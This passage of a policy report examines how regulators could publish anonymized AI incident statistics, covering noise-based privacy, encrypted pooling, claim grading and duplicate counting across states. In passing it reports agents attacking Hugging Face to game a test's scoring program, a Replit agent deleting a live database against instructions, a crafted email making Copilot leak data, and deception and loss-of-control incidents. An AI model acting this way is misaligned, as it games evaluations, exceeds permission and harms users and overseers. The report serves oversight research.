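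Waiting longer to publish doesn't make the noise smaller relative to the total. Over five years the six developers might report 125 incidents, but each firm could also contribute up to 100, so the noise would have to be five times larger than for one year and would obscure the total just as much. Publishing every year would be worse, because the epsilons of separate reports add up. To keep a firm's five-year epsilon at 1, each report could use only 0.2, which requires a noise scale of 100 every year.

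Dwork and Roth (2014) note in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the standard introduction to the field, that most research concerns a single, unchanging database. A regulator that receives new filings every year has a harder task. With bell-curve (Gaussian) noise, the privacy loss from five reports is only about 2.2 times the loss from one. But a reader who adds up five such reports gets the same relative error as from a single report.

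Extra years do help if the regulator promises to hide only what a firm reported in any one year, not its reports over all five. A five-year total would then need noise of scale 20, with a standard deviation of 28 against a total of 125. That is accurate enough to tell a bad period from a quiet one. But a firm's whole record would have an epsilon of 5, so a result could be up to 148 times as likely with the firm's data as without it.

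When two states publish exact totals, officials have to compare them for dangerous differences. With noise, they know the worst case in advance because epsilons add up. If California and New York each publish at epsilon 1 and draw their noise independently, a developer covered by both faces a combined epsilon of at most 2, even if the officials never speak. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* gives this as a main reason to look beyond suppression. Fifty-four bodies own parts of the US employment and wage data, and each may publish its own figures, so one state's release combined with a national one could undo the protection of another state's data.

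### Versions made for lopsided data

The choice between hiding a firm and hiding an incident resembles one that business statisticians face, between hiding an employer and hiding one employee. Disneyland Resort, for example, employs about 36,000 people in Orange County, California. Just enough noise to hide one employee would reveal the resort's workforce too precisely, while enough to hide the whole resort would make the regional figures meaningless.

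One response is to accept weaker protection for larger businesses and calculate how much weaker it is for each. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) took this approach, and *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) followed with methods in which protection weakens more slowly as a business's contribution grows. The wage-data paper objects that strictly weaker guarantees for some businesses are hard to defend as policy. The objection is stronger for AI filings, because a developer that found more incidents by improving its monitoring would lose protection.

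The paper's own approach puts a band around each business's true number and makes the values inside hard to tell apart. In the version the paper recommends, two values belong to the same band if their square roots differ by no more than a set amount. The approach doesn't hide whether a business is in the data, because the existence of a business like Disneyland is already public. This fits frontier developers, whose identities are mostly public.

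If that amount is 1, A's 14 incidents would be hard to distinguish from any number between 8 and 22, B's 5 from any number between 2 and 10, and F's zero from 1. The regulator could do this by adding bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the square root of the total, then squaring the result. A total of 25 has a square root of 5, so the published figure would fall between 16 (4²) and 36 (6²) about two-thirds of the time. A rival who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm could tell a company's count from another number in its range at most 26% of the time.

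This is a clear improvement on a standard deviation of 28, because it no longer tries to hide the difference between 14 incidents and none. But the total is still too noisy to be useful. If the regulator published 25 one year, the next year's figure would have to reach about 54 before a reader could be 95% confident that the rise wasn't due to noise alone. The threshold would be even higher after allowing for chance variation in a small number of incidents. These methods were built for data on more than 10 million workplaces, and six firms are too few for them.

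### Adding up numbers that nobody shows

Secure multi-party computation hides the inputs but keeps the answer exact. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) defines it as a way for several parties to calculate something together without revealing anything about their inputs "besides what can be inferred from the output".

The simplest version needs only a circle of people, as Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains. Applied to the six developers, it would go like this:

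1. A picks a secret random number, say 500, adds its 14 incidents and passes 514 to B.
2. B adds its 5 and passes 519 to C, and so on around the circle.
3. F, which has nothing to add, hands 525 back to A.
4. A subtracts 500 and announces the total of 25.

No developer has seen another's number, but B and D could cheat by comparing the totals they saw. B passed on 519 and D received 522, so C must have reported 3.

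The university's real system has two operators. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up all the random numbers and gives the university only their sum, which the university subtracts from the sum of the disguised totals.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city to close pay gaps, needed such a system because ordinary pooling had failed. Employers had pledged to share their pay data but feared lawsuits and commercial harm, according to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024). Organizations that might have held the data feared lawsuits too. The system took two years to get running, partly because the researchers spent so long explaining it to employers.

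The first report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. The latest round used 125,000 employee records from 101 organizations. The gap in base pay narrowed from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

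Part of the change came from men's pay, which fell while women's stayed fairly stable, and the researchers said their data couldn't explain why. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe a related drawback, which is that everyone has to agree on the questions before a round of data collection begins, and nobody can add any later. This works for a wage gap, which researchers measure the same way every two years, but less well for AI incidents. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, officials would want answers to questions that nobody had thought of in January.

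The system also relies on its two operators, the university and the council, not colluding. Himmelsbach and colleagues acknowledge that the two could in theory combine what they hold and read the employers' data. The risk of lawsuits and reputational damage is meant to deter the operators.

Massachusetts has since chosen the same technology for the pay data that employers with 100 or more workers must file by law. This is a useful precedent for AI regulators because it shows that a government can require data without insisting on a readable copy.

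### A few large companies pool their losses

The closest precedent in subject and size is SCRAM, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) system for pooling data on cyberattacks, introduced by de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020). It builds on proposals such as *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011), in which Abbe, Khandani and Lo showed how banks could add up sensitive exposures without disclosing them to each other.

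In SCRAM, each company encrypts its records before sending them. A central server adds them up without decrypting them, and every company must then use its own secret key to decrypt the result. This protects the companies well, but if a regulator used the same design, one developer could block the annual total by withholding its key.

MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, took part in the first trial of SCRAM. A later paper from the same project gives the number as six. SCRAM pooled data on 50 security incidents and calculated which missing or failed defenses had cost the companies most. Three kinds of failure had each caused more than $1 million in total losses: not stopping malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorized ports (network channels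 that should be closed), and managing activity logs poorly.

Every company had said that it blocked unauthorized ports, yet that safeguard was still failing expensively. The companies learned this without anyone reading their files, and an assessor of AI companies would want that kind of finding.

*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* describes SCRAM less favorably, as a relatively simple prototype that could only count and add, and that required people to enter data by hand on computers disconnected from networks. One company also submitted data in the wrong format, a mistake that a clerk handling ordinary filings would have spotted and called about.

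### What the answer gave away

The project's second round is the best evidence on whether encryption protects firms when few of them have anything to report. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues pooled data from 25 large companies in one industry, covering incidents between January 2021 and June 2023 that each cost more than $5,000. Only three companies had any, and they reported four incidents costing $580,000 in total, an average of $145,000.

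The results also included the number of losses in each of several bands. Two companies had lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and the third between $5,000 and $50,000. Reynolds and colleagues estimated the largest loss by subtracting $50,000 from the total for the smallest loss and another $50,000 as the least the second company could have lost. This left $480,000, which they lowered to $450,000 to allow for the uncertainty.

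The two larger losses must add up to at least $530,000, so the larger one was at least $265,000, and the band limits it to at most $500,000. Any company in the group that knew one of the three losses could narrow this range.

The breakdown by failed defense reveals more. The method split each incident's cost equally among the defenses that had failed. Two backup measures each had $75,000 of losses, a login safeguard had $15,000, and staff training had $90,000, the sum of $75,000 and $15,000. The simplest explanation is that training and both backup measures failed in one incident, at $75,000 each, and training and the login safeguard failed in another, at $15,000 each. The first incident would then have cost at least $225,000. Other combinations also fit, so this is only a guess, but the encryption did not prevent it.

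Magrefty showed in his 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, that SCRAM's results revealed sensitive information about individual companies. He used a linear program, a standard technique for finding which values are consistent with a set of equations and limits. He also judged existing privacy methods inadequate for small data sets and proposed two of his own.

One method turns each company's number into yes-or-no questions and has the company randomly change some of its answers. Suppose each of the six developers is asked whether it has suffered a theft, and answers truthfully with 75% probability and falsely otherwise. A regulator could correct for the false answers on average, but if two developers had suffered thefts, its estimate would have a standard deviation of about 2.1. This is less accurate than adding Laplace noise to the true count, but no developer has to trust the regulator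 with its true answer.

The other method puts similar values into groups and publishes a summary of each group. Among the six developers, A's 14 is so far from the rest that it would naturally form its own group, which would expose it. To avoid this, the regulator would have to group A with B, and their average of 9.5 would not accurately describe either developer.

The SCRAM team recognized the danger from the start and said that a larger sample would reduce the chance of revealing the size of a single event, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. MIT News reported that the team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies. An AI regulator can't expand its sample in the same way until there are more frontier developers.

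### Where encryption would add something

Cal OES would gain little from encrypted pooling for its annual incident report. It already receives the filings, and the published total would be the same. Encryption would remove the risk that somebody steals the files, which matters when they describe unrepaired flaws, but staff need to read the filings to respond to an emergency.

Secure computation would be more useful between regulators. California, New York and Illinois may each receive a report of the same incident, so adding up their totals could count it three times. With secure computation, the three agencies could match reports by company and date and calculate only the number of distinct incidents. Reynolds and colleagues list an Estonian project that linked private data sets this way. State agencies can often share incident reports directly, but California's law doesn't provide for sending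 them abroad. Encrypted matching might let a foreign regulator take part, although a lawyer could argue that submitting even an encrypted file counts as disclosing it.

For a simple sum, regulators need at least three participants, just as a published cell needs at least three contributors. Even then, two participants could subtract their combined numbers from the total to find the third's.

Encrypted pooling is most useful for facts that companies won't file at all, especially the denominators of incident rates. Developers may not want a regulator, or anyone who later obtains its files, to know how many hours their agents run. They could submit encrypted hours and incident counts, and the calculation could return only the industry's rate. If the rate were 0.5 incidents per million hours, a reader who knew there had been 25 incidents could work out that the industry's agents had run for 50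 million hours, but not how many hours each company's agents had run.

However, the calculation uses whatever the companies enter. A developer that reported twice its actual hours would make the whole industry look safer, and nobody would see the false number. Reynolds and colleagues couldn't clean their self-reported data because they never saw any company's entry. A regulator could require developers to keep the underlying records and have an auditor compare a few of them with the encrypted entries, though the auditor would then see those entries.

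Developers also have to be willing to join. Many of the companies the SCRAM team approached wanted to see the first results before contributing. The 25 companies that later took part had expected larger losses, and several suspected the group had attracted unusually careful firms. A voluntary pool of AI developers would probably have the same bias, so its rate would describe the developers least likely to have problems.

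The companies can avoid some of the leakage by choosing what the calculation returns. They could program it to apply a disclosure rule before anyone sees the answer, such as returning the number of thefts only if at least three companies had a theft. Or it could answer a single question, such as whether at least half of the developers monitor most of their agents' activity.

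## What an international assessment could conclude from such figures

International assessors have to turn a regulator's figures into statements that governments can rely on. They could cite the same table for "Developers reported a theft of model weights last year" and "Thefts of model weights are becoming more common", but it might support only one of them. Assessors should therefore grade each claim separately instead of deciding once whether the table is good evidence.

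### How assessors judge their sources

The International AI Safety Report began with an interim edition in May 2024, in which Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, promised that the writers would cite only high-quality sources. They didn't insist on peer review, because the field moves so fast. Instead they listed six signs of quality:

- The source makes an original contribution.
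- It engages with existing research.
- It discusses objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods and discusses the choice of them.
- It states the limitations of those methods.
- It has influenced other scientists.

Cal OES's annual report would easily count as original because nobody else holds the filings, and nobody expects an official statistic to review the literature. It could well fail on methods and limitations, since the law doesn't require the agency to explain how it counts, but a page of notes would fix that.

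The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) marks references with industry affiliations with an asterisk. A state agency's total would presumably have no asterisk, although nearly all the data behind it would come from companies. Assessors who cite the total should state in the text where the data came from.

That edition came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025. If the next one keeps a similar schedule, it will stop taking evidence before Cal OES's first report is due, so the state's figures for 2026 could not appear until the edition after that.

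*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) shows how the grading could be done. It scores studies with a published rubric and fixed rules for combining the scores, so that other researchers can grade later studies on the same basis. It also leaves out most studies that tested only a single model. An anonymous total could have the same weakness, and readers couldn't tell whether 25 incidents involved ten models or one.

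### Seven claims, graded

Suppose the regulator of the six invented developers publishes the total of 25 incidents and a range for each type: 10 to 19 losses of control, 5 to 9 deceptions, 1 to 4 weight thefts and 1 to 4 cases of physical harm.

| Claim | Support from the figures | What the assessment could write |
|---|---|---|
| This type of event has occurred | Strong | "Developers reported at least one theft of model weights" |
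| It happens about this often | Fair, as a minimum | "Developers reported 25 incidents and probably missed others" |
| It is becoming more common | Weak | "Reports rose, perhaps because companies monitored more" |
| This type is the most common | Fair | "Loss of control was the type that developers reported most" |
| This is what caused it | None | Nothing without descriptions of the cases |
| These models or safeguards failed | None | Nothing without named tests or disclosures |
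| The next one could be this severe | None | Nothing |

One genuine case is enough to show that something can happen, so even a band of 1 to 4 supports the claim that a theft occurred. Assessors should still ask what kind of case it was. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates harm that people suffered from harm that was only shown to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. An official category such as "loss of control" could contain both kinds.

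The total gives only a minimum for how often incidents occur, and that minimum may rise long after the year ends. OpenAI has said it will need months to review its records of agent activity, and it has been notifying "dozens of third parties", according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Any reportable incidents it finds would enter later totals, even if they happened in 2026.

Small totals jump by chance, and a new definition or better monitoring can also raise them. A single company can also produce a trend. Kumar and colleagues checked how much their catalog of 487 incidents depended on a few sources. Among the cases where a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. The share rose to 31% without the largest source and to 40% without the ten largest.

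A regulator could run the same check by recalculating the change without each developer in turn. It could then publish the result in one sentence, such as "the total rose whichever developer we leave out". If the whole rise came from A, the regulator would have to disclose that one developer was responsible to be honest about it. Rivals might guess which one, but assessors would know not to call the rise an industry trend.

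The bands show that loss of control was the most commonly reported type, because its lowest possible count, 10, exceeds the highest possible count for any other type. However, the mix of types depends on how incidents come to light. In Kumar and colleagues' catalog, real harm occurred in 84% of the attacks and attempts seen in actual use and 95% of the failures not triggered by an attacker, but in only 1% of responsibly disclosed flaws and 3% of research demonstrations. The overall share of 38% mostly reflects how many records of each kind the catalog contained. Loss of control might likewise be the most common type in a regulator's table because a company notices a model on the open internet more easily than a model that lies.

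Causes are much harder to establish than events. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated their confidence that an AI agent had acted separately from their confidence about why. Their table has 16 entries, some covering several incidents. They were highly confident that an agent was responsible in 13 entries, but highly confident of the cause in only one, a controlled economic experiment.

The attack on Hugging Face has three competing explanations. Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the test's answers. METR found that most joined out of curiosity about the scoring program, which they hoped to trick. OpenAI says most already had the right answer but believed the program also checked how they had reached it. In July, Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on the test setup, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning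 on this point had been biased. An official required to enter one cause per case might have entered the wrong one.

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), finding the causes of an incident requires activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident databases lack all of these, but mandatory reporting could supply them. California doesn't ask for them on its form.

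Removing a company's name usually means removing the model's name as well, and models differ widely. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. A total that mixes old and new models hides this improvement. For claims about particular models, assessors should cite tests that name them, such as AISI's.

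The figures don't show how severe the incidents are. If 25 incidents happen in each of two years and nothing else changes, there is an even chance that the second year will include an incident worse than any in the first, because the worst of the 50 is equally likely to fall in either year. The chance would be the same with 5 incidents a year or 500.

Recording the harm done would help only a little, because harm depends partly on luck. In AISI's test, an agent's malicious code did no damage because a human maintainer refused to accept it and a member of the public ran it in isolation. A table of harm would have recorded this attack as zero, though it could have succeeded against someone less careful.

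### One incident in several totals

Once more than one state publishes a total, adding the totals could count the same incident more than once. Suppose California, New York and Illinois report 6, 5 and 4 incidents. If California's six include every incident reported to the other two states, there were 6 distinct incidents. If no incident was reported to more than one state, there were 15. The actual number could be anything from 6 to 15.

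The states could settle the matter by publishing how many incidents they share:

distinct incidents = sum of the totals − incidents shared by each pair + incidents shared by all three

For example, if California and New York share 4, California and Illinois share 3, New York and Illinois share 3, and all three share 2, the number is 15 − 10 + 2 = 7.

For these three states, the true number would probably be near the bottom of the range, because their laws cover much the same companies and use similar wording. A European regulator's total might overlap less with California's. But one attack could still produce filings on both continents because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, harm can occur outside the country where a developer built the system.

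Researchers who work from public sources can match reports of the same event. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate incidents and merged 115 duplicates, nearly one in five. They matched records by identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the vendor and date, and similar titles. A person reviewed every proposed match. An anonymized total includes none of these details, so its readers cannot check for duplicates in this way.

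Differences in counting make the range unreliable. If New York counted one attack as two incidents and California counted it as one, the true number could be smaller than the largest total. One state may also include sandbox escapes that another leaves out.

Reporting years can differ in practice even though all three annual reports are due on January 1. A developer that discovers an incident on December 20 must tell New York within 72 hours but can wait until January 4 to tell California. The incident could then appear in New York's total one year and in California's the next, so an assessor comparing the two states in either year would see a difference caused only by the deadlines.

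The simplest remedy is a shared incident number. The first regulator to receive a report would issue a random number, and the company would quote it in every later filing about that incident. Regulators could compare their lists, but they should publish only how many different numbers they hold, because the lists could identify companies. For example, if readers knew that A had stopped reporting to California under the federal exemption, a number that appeared only on New York's list would probably belong to A.

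The overlap between the two states' filings can't reliably be used to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With 6 incidents in California, 5 in New York and 4 in both, this method gives 6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5 incidents, of which 7 were reported to at least one state. That would wrongly suggest that almost nothing was missing. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, but a company that hides an incident hides it from both states. Kumar and colleagues also warn that duplicates can't show how many events never became public.

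### Checking a total without seeing the filings

Nobody outside government can repeat Cal OES's count, because the original filings are confidential and the law doesn't list international assessors among the permitted recipients. Assessors therefore need some other reason to believe that the agency counted correctly and that the companies filed the reports they were required to.

A published method would help with the counting by explaining how officials merge reports, handle corrections and choose categories. Kumar and colleagues kept a record of every merge so that users could audit it. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the team didn't claim independent agreement. With a few dozen incidents, Cal OES could improve on this by having two officials classify each one separately. Publishing how often they agreed, such as on 23 of 25 incidents,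 would reveal nothing about any company.

An auditor with access to the files could then check the total against them and confirm that officials had followed the published method. California's law lets Cal OES share incident reports with "appropriate state agencies", a term that probably covers a state auditing body.

Neither step would show that companies had reported everything. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues say more positively in *Trust but Verify* that the law's approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. Both views can be right if officials have the power to check but no routine for doing it.

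Before the law existed, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that a developer that regularly shares incidents gives evidence that it finds and admits them, but would need additional mechanisms to show that its list is complete. For AI agents, that probably means letting an auditor search a sample of the company's logs for unreported incidents.

### Asking the regulator, or reading the files

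Assessors could get more from the same files by sending the regulator their own questions. They might ask how many incidents an outsider noticed before the developer did. Officials would work out the answer, apply a disclosure rule and reply, for example, "at least five". Some questions need only a yes or no, such as whether most losses of control began in a test environment.

Answers that are each safe to release can together reveal confidential information, because readers can subtract one from another, just as they can with published totals. The regulator would need to check each new question against all its earlier answers. It should also publish every answer, so that nobody gains a private advantage and other scientists can see the evidence.

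No state law entitles assessors to a reply to their questions, but Cal OES could include answers in its annual report, which must already contain anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. Assessors could submit questions in September and read the answers in January. Questions about internal-use assessments would suit New York or Illinois better, since their reports can include other safety information.

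Informal contact would be easy, since a lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report co-wrote *Trust but Verify* with someone who now works at Cal OES. But a private reply would be hard to cite, and other scientists couldn't check it.

Restricted access would go further by letting vetted experts read the filings in a secure room or computer system, with officials checking any results before the experts took them out. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes disclosure control for counts and averages as well established. Releasing detailed records openly is harder, because people can match them with public data, and language models now make it feasible to match free text at scale. This favors giving experts controlled access to the files over publishing them with names removed.

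Kolt and colleagues propose that independent experts see risk assessments, incidents, near misses and safeguards, while only governments see details of training runs and planned models. They admit that the two categories overlap, since a method for making a model behave well can also reveal how a company built the model.

*Trust but Verify* would require experts to have strong information security, knowledge that the government lacks and a talent for spotting vulnerabilities. It lists independence as a requirement for government recipients but not for experts, for whom it may matter just as much. Since working on the paper, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Someone who had read every developer's incident reports would be a valuable hire, so the vetting should include rules about later jobs.

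| Route | Claims it could support | Added risk for companies | What it requires in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | Occurrence, minimum frequency, most reported type | Rivals draw inferences from the numbers | All three states already require some aggregate |
| Total with a published method and an auditor's statement | The same, with more confidence | Very little | Nothing new for the method; the auditor probably counts as a state agency |
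| Answers to assessors' questions | Also trends and failed safeguards, if the filings contain the facts | Readers combine the answers | Nothing new if the answers appear in the annual report |
| Restricted access | Also causes and near misses | An expert leaks or later joins a rival | Probably an amendment in California; New York might admit a foreign government agency |

Restricted access is the only one of these routes likely to support claims about causes, but it is the hardest to arrange internationally. The panel that advises the International AI Safety Report includes representatives nominated by China and by allies of the United States. California officials would be very reluctant to show all of them a report about stolen model weights, and giving access to only some would make the assessment less international. Readers would also have to trust conclusions drawn from files that nobody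 but the experts could see, as with METR's pooled assessment.

The level of detail can vary with the audience. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends different levels of protection for reports intended for public release, for reproducing an incident or for a court. It suggests that standard reports leave out narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. However, leaving out the narrative usually means leaving out the cause of the incident.

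### The smallest useful table

Six entries would give assessors enough to interpret a total. The example uses the invented developers and adds some figures of its own.

| Entry | Example | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | 6 | Optional in California and New York; Illinois must publish a list of large frontier developers |
| Firms that filed | At least 4 | Optional in all three states |
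| Definition in force | Critical safety incidents, including sandbox escapes | Optional, though anyone can read the statute |
| Reports received and reviewed | 33 received, 31 reviewed, 25 separate incidents | California must cover the incidents it has reviewed; the number of reports received is optional |
| Types, in bands | Loss of control 10 to 19, deception 5 to 9, weight theft 1 to 4, physical harm 1 to 4 | All three states must give aggregated incident information but can choose the form |
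| Changes since last year | 25 incidents, up from 22; same firms, definition and counting rules | Optional in all three states |

In the example, two of the 33 reports still await review, four repeat or correct others, and two describe events outside the definition, which leaves 25 incidents. Without this breakdown, an assessor couldn't tell whether a low count meant few incidents or many unreviewed reports.

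The regulator gives the number of filers as "at least 4" because F could work out from the exact number, five, that all of its rivals had filed. In a year when a company joined, the regulator could also give the total as a range, such as 20 to 29, to make the newcomer's share harder to guess.

Cal OES could publish all of this without new legislation, as long as no entry compromised trade secrets or security. The number of covered firms may be the hardest entry to fill in, and the agency might have to write "at least six".

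According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the Attorney General publish a yearly summary of all critical incident reports, whereas the annual incident report in the enacted law covers only the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

Legislators who want to make the table compulsory can look to European aviation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites an EU regulation that requires reporting and the removal of identities, and provides for non-punitive treatment of the people who report.

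### When the official count is low

Even a crude official count would improve on press reports in some ways. As *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) explains, incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and the kinds of harm that journalists cover, and they mix allegations with established facts. Developers can keep quiet to stay out of the news, but they are legally required to tell the state about reportable incidents. Assessors would also know which kinds of company an official total was supposed to cover. But the total wouldn't correct the bias toward large companies, because California's law applies only to developers that can afford enormous training runs.

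A reassuringly low number is the greater worry. Lemieux and Abouzeid read California's definition as excluding nearly all of the 18 incidents they studied, though they say a firm answer would need separate legal analysis. California could therefore truthfully report zero incidents for a year in which they found 18 in public documents, even if a few of those took place in simulations or experiments. An assessment that cites a total of zero should print the definition and the public count beside it.

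Under such a narrow definition, a report of zero incidents is almost no evidence that a year was safe, though a report of one or more is strong evidence that it was dangerous. As a rough illustration, suppose an assessor thinks a given year was equally likely to have been dangerous, with dozens of near misses, or quiet. Suppose also that the state would report zero in 90% of dangerous years and 98% of quiet ones. After a zero, the probability that the year was dangerous falls only from 50% to 48% (0.90 / 1.88). After a report of one or more incidents, it rises to 83% (0.10 / 0.12).

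A wider definition would make a zero much more informative. If the state reported zero in only 5% of dangerous years and 50% of quiet ones, a zero would cut the probability of a dangerous year to about 9%. But the 5% figure depends on companies looking for incidents. If they monitored less, the state would report zero in more dangerous years, so assessors would need to know how much monitoring had changed before treating a zero as reassuring.
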